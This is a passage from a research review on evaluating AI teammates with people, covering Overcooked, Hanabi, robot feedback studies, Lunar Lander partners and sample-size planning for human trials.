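In Optional Collaboration, people found the agent they edited more fluent to work with than the one that retrained itself (p < .01). In the other kitchen, Forced Coordination, ratings did not differ. The Optional Collaboration result favours control over automatic adaptation, but the retraining agent had only a few minutes of play to learn from, and its adaptation was not hidden. Agents that train in advance to identify a partner's strategy would be a much stronger comparison.

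Editing also let people improve a weak agent. In Optional Collaboration, the tree agent averaged 171 points with its training partner, compared with 295 for the Fictitious Co-Play agent. The latter had the best results with people in Forced Coordination, and in Optional Collaboration it beat every group except the one that could edit. People also trusted it more than the hidden tree agent or the one that retrained itself, so in this study trust went with a better score. Editing suited some people far more than others. People rated the interface's usability at 58 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 28, and those who already knew decision trees improved more.

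### Glancing, listening and setting up

These interfaces take up a player's attention at different times. A player has to read a message while the soup is cooking. An arrow appears where the player is already looking, and they can ignore it when the two cooks are far apart. A setting takes no effort once the round begins, but it can't show which way the agent is about to turn. Wang and colleagues and McDonald and Gonzalez did not compare their interfaces with messages, so the difference in effort is an inference from how each interface works.

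Four studies from 2025 and 2026 directly compare a display against speech. All four used physical robots that had not been trained as partners in simulation, and none tested typed messages.

The best controlled is by Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*. Twenty-five people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guessed which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The robot's movement was a blend of the two commands:

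u = (1 − α)·u_h + α·u_r

u_h is the person's command and u_r is the robot's. The robot's share, α, grows as it becomes more confident in its guess. If the guess is wrong, the person has to fight the robot for control. The researchers kept this system the same and changed only how people learned of the guess, which was through a box round the object on a tablet or through speech in headphones. Each came in a short form and in a long form that included the robot's confidence in other objects.

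The robot's guess matched the person's goal more often with each of the four forms of feedback than with none, and the four did not differ significantly. But people said that the display helped them understand the robot more than speech did, and that they trusted the robot more with the display (p = .001 for each). The robot was no better at following their goals with the display, so its performance doesn't explain the extra trust. Trust was significantly higher than with no feedback in only one of eight tests, with the short display in the more cluttered of two tasks (5.5 against 4.6 out of 7).

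The long spoken form was especially unpopular. Nobody preferred it in the simpler task, and two people did in the cluttered one. A sentence giving the robot's confidence in two objects takes about eight seconds to say, and the robot's guess may have changed by then. Extra detail was less of a burden on the tablet. About half of the people preferred the long display in the simple task, but about half preferred the single box in the cluttered one.

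A person who can see the wrong guess can also correct it with the joystick, so the study can't separate the benefit of better prediction from the benefit of better control.

A display helps only if people look at it. *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers* (Nukala, Sushma and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot that brought drinks to 24 people who were playing a typing game on their phones. When it arrived silently, 19 of them did not notice it. In the second part, the robot always made a sound before indicating which of two cups to take. When it combined speech, a picture on its screen and a small movement, 23 people took the right cup. When it used only the movement, bowing and turning the correct cup towards them, 11 did.

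Nukala and colleagues conclude that speech is better for getting attention and a screen is better for making the robot's intention clear, but their questionnaire does not support the claim about the screen. People rated speech 4.1 out of 5 for making the robot's goals clear and the screen 3.7, and the two did not differ significantly on any rating. One advantage of the screen was that people could look at it when it suited them, whereas they had to remember what the robot had said.

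Speech worked better than lights when people's hands and eyes were busy. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) tested a cart of medical supplies during simulated emergencies. A hidden operator made the cart either name the drawer that held an item or flash the drawer's lights. Staff reported less effort with speech than with lights (p = .021) or an ordinary cart (p = .019). However, only 45 of the 115 participants filled in the workload survey, and the overall test across all the survey's measures was not significant (p = .086).

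The best channel may also depend on the message. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar cart with 84 people in teams of three or four. Workload was lower when the cart used speech to say where things were and lights to remind the team about medication than when it did the reverse. Both channels changed at once, so it is unclear which change mattered more. The researchers also shortened "Kindly open drawer 1" to "Drawer 1" because people in a pilot started searching the drawers before the cart had finished speaking.

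## Do simulated tests predict what happens with people?

Researchers usually choose between training methods by pairing the agents with simulated partners, because tests with people are slow. This works only if the agents that score highest in simulation are also the best partners for people. The checks described so far don't establish whether they are. Puig and colleagues compared only two robots. DeepMind's replayed Playhouse scenarios ranked agents much as live partners did, but most involved requests that needed little further cooperation.

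The clearest tests come from the card game Hanabi, although it is not an embodied task because players don't move or handle objects in a world. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team scores by building five coloured piles in numerical order, and three wrong plays end the game. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. The rules forbid all other communication, so people can judge a partner by little except its moves.

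### Similar scores and a clear favourite

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two agents. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules based on conventions that human players use. The other was trained by reinforcement learning with Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues had designed for cooperation with strangers. Other-Play discourages an agent from relying on arbitrary choices, such as giving one colour a secret meaning. The Other-Play agent had the highest published cross-play score, 22.5 out of 25, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and to prefer it.

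After a practice game, each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .71), although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. People still favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent they preferred, trusted, understood and thought the better player. Three people scored 24 points, one short of perfect, in a game with Other-Play. Each of them scored at least 20 points more in total with Other-Play than with SmartBot, yet gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

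Players' comments suggest why. Other-Play sometimes ignored hints, and one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low mental workload with this agent because they had given up trying to work with it.

In the ratings after each game, experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than SmartBot, while novices rated the two about the same. Nineteen of the 29 participants counted as experienced, so a group with more beginners might have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

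Cross-play scores also poorly predicted how many points agents would score with people. Siu and colleagues list results from an earlier small test in which Other-Play averaged 15.8 points with people and an agent trained by ordinary self-play averaged 9.2. Their cross-play scores had been 22.5 and 21.1. Cross-play ranked the two agents correctly, but the gap between them was 1.4 points in cross-play and 6.6 with people. In those cross-play games, each partner had learned by the same method as the agent, whereas people often learn by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing it afterwards.

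### What goes with a good rating

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment to find measurements that predict people's opinions of AI teammates (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). They first had a pool of Hanabi agents play 125 games in every pairing. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, from a set of eight agents in the pool. The first game with each agent was practice. The teamwork rating, with a maximum of about 35, was the sum of six answers about teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding.

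The table gives the correlation between several measures and this rating. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The correlations leave out an agent that moved at random, because it distorted many of the results.

| Measure | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How much one player's move reveals about the partner's next move | 0.33 (curved relation) |
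| Variety of the agent's moves | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same method | 0.23 (learned agents only) |
| Score of the human–AI team itself | 0.20 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Score with agents of other methods | 0.05 (not significant) |

An agent's average score with agents made by other methods was the worst predictor of how it did with people, although this form of cross-play seems closer to meeting a stranger than pairing agents made by the same method. Agents trained with Other-Play and a related method, Any-Play, scored highest on this test. But people rated both low and scored fewer points with them than with agents trained by off-belief learning, which in its basic form teaches an agent to act on what the game has revealed and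 not on guesses about its partner's habits. The result depends partly on which agents were in the test pool. Several were close relatives of the Other-Play agent, which may have raised its score without making it easier for people to play with.

All of these correlations are fairly weak, but most could hardly have been strong. Every measure except the human–AI score gives each agent a single value, so it can't explain why people rated the same agent differently. If B is the share of the variation in ratings that lies between agents, no such measure can have a correlation with the ratings above √B. If B were 0.15, for example, the limit would be 0.39, and a correlation of 0.33 would mean that the measure predicted the agents' average ratings quite well.

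A bigger problem is that the table covers only seven agents, and it is easy to fit a curve to seven points. Hundreds of ratings make the p-values small, but they don't show that the same pattern would hold for an eighth agent. Variety is an especially doubtful training target. The agent that moved at random had the most varied moves and the lowest rating, so rewarding variety alone could produce a worse partner.

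Siu and colleagues emphasise that a team's own score predicted its rating less well than several measurements made without people. But the team's score was noisy because it came from a few games with one person, while the other measurements were averages over many games. People scored more with the off-belief agents than with Other-Play or Any-Play, and also rated them higher, which suggests that points matter more to people than the correlation of 0.20 between score and rating implies.

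Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, the agent should have known the card was unplayable. Such moves made up about 1% of turns or less in games between programs. A simulated partner loses a few points after a mistake like this and keeps playing the same way, but a person may stop trusting the agent.

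Players in the 2025 study gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings. The paper treats this as support for the 2021 result, even though players clearly preferred SmartBot in 2021. The difference may be due to how experienced the players were. In 2021, the experienced players were the ones who disliked Other-Play, and only 93 of the 241 players in 2025 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

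### Simulated partners with human reflexes

Simulated tests might better predict results with people if the simulated partners had human limits. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, tried this in Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land gently between two flags. They split the controls so the agent fires the main engine and its partner fires the side thrusters. Neither can land the craft alone, so a person can't make up for a useless agent by doing the whole job.

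The simulated partners see the game late. Each has its own average delay of 80–110 milliseconds for noticing and deciding and another 60–80 for pressing a key. It then needs 120–150 milliseconds before it can start another action. Small changes also escape it. A partner registers a change in speed only if the change is at least

max(0.02, w·|v|)

where v is the last speed it registered and w is between 0.07 and 0.11, a range taken from experiments on human vision. With w = 0.1, a partner that believes the craft is moving at speed 1 will miss any change smaller than 0.1. The partners learn to fly under these limits by ordinary reinforcement learning, and no recordings of people go into their training.

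To see whether the result resembled human play, the researchers compared 45 constrained and 45 unconstrained agents with 20 people, all flying alone. They described each player by 22 features, such as how long they held each key, and measured the distance between two groups as

D(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

X and X′ are random players from one group, and Y and Y′ are random players from the other. The first term measures how far apart players from different groups are, and the other two subtract the spread within each group. The constrained agents were 4.1 from the human group and the unconstrained agents were 7.4 from it, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart. People held the side thrusters for 299 milliseconds at a time, compared with 280 for the constrained agents and 47 for the unconstrained agents.

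The constrained agents therefore play more like people, but they are too uniform. Human scores had a standard deviation of 211 points, compared with 50 for the constrained agents. Many beginners crash repeatedly, and none of the simulated agents represent them well.

Simmons and colleagues then trained agents to work with four kinds of partner and tested them on new partners of every kind.

| The agent trained with | Score with new partners of that kind | Score with the other three kinds |
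|---|---|---|
| Constrained partners | 203 | 267 |
| A population of trained agents | 278 | 243 |
| Fictitious Co-Play partners | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learned alongside it | 243 | 223 |

When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on identical partners that neither had trained with, those trained with constrained partners did about as well as those trained with a population or by Fictitious Co-Play. All three methods averaged between 244 and 252 points over the four kinds of partner, while agents that had learned alongside one partner averaged 228. The abstract goes beyond what the table shows when it describes the agents trained with constrained partners as the only ones whose performance does not depend on how their training partners were made. Every agent did worst with constrained partners, so an agent that trained with them was likely to score higher once it met easier ones.

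The researchers plan to test the same four methods with 100 people. Each person will fly 20 short rounds alone, 20 with an agent from each method, and 20 more alone. The researchers will train ten copies of each agent, and ten people will play with each copy, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky training run. When they described the plan in October 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place.

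Cross-play results only roughly predict how the four methods will rank in this study: three should be about equal and the fourth should come last. Results with constrained partners alone predict a clearer ranking, with scores of about 203, 193, 183 and 174 points for the methods in the order the table lists them. If the methods rank the same way with people, constrained partners may be a better stand-in for people than partners made in other ways. However, the first two scores are too close to separate reliably, and the top agent had an advantage because it had trained with constrained partners.

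### An agent that always goes the same way round

Simulated partners usually follow fixed habits, while people adjust to the agent they are playing with. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where this difference probably changed how the agents ranked. Its method, COLE, keeps adding new agents to a population and trains each one mostly with partners that the population finds hard to work with. When paired with a human proxy, the COLE agent scored higher than four older agents in all five original Overcooked kitchens.

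In the user study, 130 people played one-minute games with the COLE agent and one of the others. The proxy's prediction was mostly right. COLE did best in three kitchens, and in Cramped Room it was level with all but the self-play agent. But in Coordination Ring, people scored slightly higher with the MEP agent, which had trained with partners rewarded for varied behaviour.

Recordings showed that the MEP agent always went round the ring counterclockwise. People quickly noticed and adapted their own routes to it. The COLE agent changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts. Li and colleagues say that MEP's fixed route led people to overrate its contribution. But teams also scored more with MEP, so the ratings were at least partly deserved.

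A fixed route does not always help. The 2019 self-play agents followed fixed routes in the same kitchen, and people kept running into them. Those agents changed direction depending on the part of the job, which may have been harder for people to learn than one direction for the whole game. Li and colleagues based their explanation on watching games, so it needs a direct test, such as making the COLE agent always circle one way.

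### A person introduced as an AI

People also have beliefs about their partner, which a simulated partner lacks. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) studied teams of three who steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One player controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed. In ten teams, all three were participants who had never done the task. In the other twelve, the third player was "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and used a voice changer.

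Teams with Alice, a supposed AI played by a human expert, passed through fewer rings than teams without Alice (p = .0001). Alice's two teammates also pressed their controls more often and talked less. The researchers partly attribute these results to the AI's limited ability to adapt to people, but that can't be right, since Alice was not an AI.

The belief that their partner was an AI is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't isolate it. Alice used a monitor and keyboard, while the participants wore headsets and held controllers. An expert may also choose different speeds from a beginner. The researchers tested the two kinds of team in separate phases, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The altered voice can't explain the whole gap, since the gap was just as clear in rounds where nobody could speak (p = .0016). A cleaner experiment would give every team the same expert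 with the same equipment and tell a random half of the teams that the expert was an AI.

### First games, later games and games alone

The length of a study can change its conclusion. In the first of three sessions, Qin and colleagues found no significant difference in rings passed between teams with Alice, the AI player, and teams with a human third player (p = .11), but participants rated Alice as less helpful and a weaker leader. By the third session, the ratings were about equal and trust in Alice had risen, but teams with Alice performed much worse (p = .001). The first session alone would suggest that people dislike an AI partner that does no harm, while the third alone would suggest that they like one that makes the team worse. The researchers did not test whether the performance gap grew between sessions, so the contrast may be somewhat smaller than these results suggest.

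Practice at the task can also look like adjustment to a partner. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose by about five points from the first set of three games to the second, even though the partner had changed in between. People must have been learning something about the game or its controls. If everyone had played with SmartBot second, this improvement would have looked like an effect of SmartBot. Siu and colleagues avoided this by varying the order of the partners.

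An agent with odd but regular habits may score worse than other agents at first, then catch up as people learn what to expect. To measure how people adapt to an agent, researchers need to have each person play several games in a row with it and score each game separately.

Games alone serve as a baseline for the agent's help and for each person's skill. The differences in skill can be enormous. In the Lunar Lander pilot, solo scores had a standard deviation of 211 points, while the averages of the four training methods in cross-play differed by at most 24. Comparing each person's games with different agents removes much of this variation, and solo rounds before and after also correct for practice. The agent's contribution is then roughly

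G = S_team − (S_before + S_after) / 2

Suppose a person scores 60 alone at the start of a session, 95 with the agent in the middle and 100 alone at the end. If the person improved steadily, they would have scored about 80 alone by the middle, so the agent added about 15 points. Using only the first solo score as the baseline would give 35 points, which includes the person's own improvement.

### A worked design

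To test whether simulated scores correctly rank four Overcooked agents by how well they play with people, researchers could choose agents with clearly different simulated scores and publish the predicted order before the human trials. Four agents can finish in 24 orders, so a random guess has about a 4% chance of matching the human results exactly, compared with 50% for two agents. If the researchers compare several kinds of simulated score, they should name one as the main forecast, because each extra forecast adds another chance of a lucky match.

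In an hour-long session, each person plays three two-minute rounds alone, six with each of the four agents, and three more alone. Everyone uses the same kitchen, and the order of the agents is balanced across people. The agents all move at the same human speed, are introduced the same way, and are told apart only by colour. Separate pairs of people play the same number of rounds to measure how well a human partner does.

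The main measure is G, averaged over the six rounds with each agent. The researchers report the first round separately because it is the only one in which the person and agent haven't played together before. They also record the agent's share of the work and how long the players block each other. At the end, people choose a partner for one more round, which is a more practical sign of preference than a rating.

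The researchers can collect ratings with a questionnaire that others have already tested. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) validates two such questionnaires, on perceived cooperativity and teaming, with data from 409 people, 94 of whom had played Hanabi with a person and with two agents. Pressing a button to flag questionable moves would distract people during a fast kitchen game, so they could mark those moves on a replay afterwards.

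Slow internet connections can make a good agent seem clumsy. The software that McDonald and Gonzalez released in 2026 reduces this problem by running the game in the participant's browser, so the game doesn't wait for a server after every move.

The number of people depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Let d be the average difference between a person's scores with two agents, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

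N = (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² + 2

people. With d = 0.35, N is 88. The two robots in the simulated house differed by about this much in speed, judging by the published p-value, but only 30 people tested them.

This formula treats each agent as the only possible product of its training method. To compare methods, the researchers also have to allow for luck in training. If τ is the standard deviation between trained copies of one method, in the same units as d, and K is the number of copies per method, the standard error of the comparison is

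SE = √( 1/N + 2τ²/K )

Suppose τ is 0.2, though a real study would have to estimate it from pilot games. With one copy of each agent and 88 people, SE is 0.30 and the chance of detecting the difference falls from 90% to about 20%. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because it doesn't reduce the second term. With 20 copies of each agent and 140 people, seven for each set of copies, SE is 0.11 and the chance returns to about 90%. If the true difference between neighbouring agents in the ranking is 0.35, a study of this size will almost never rank them in the wrong order.

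Under the same assumptions, the planned Lunar Lander study, with 100 people and ten copies, would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43. Some data will also be unusable. Li and colleagues excluded 18 of their 148 participants, whose questionnaires were incomplete or all zeros. To allow for exclusions at that rate, the kitchen study should recruit about 160 people. The researchers should set the rules for excluding participants before the first game.
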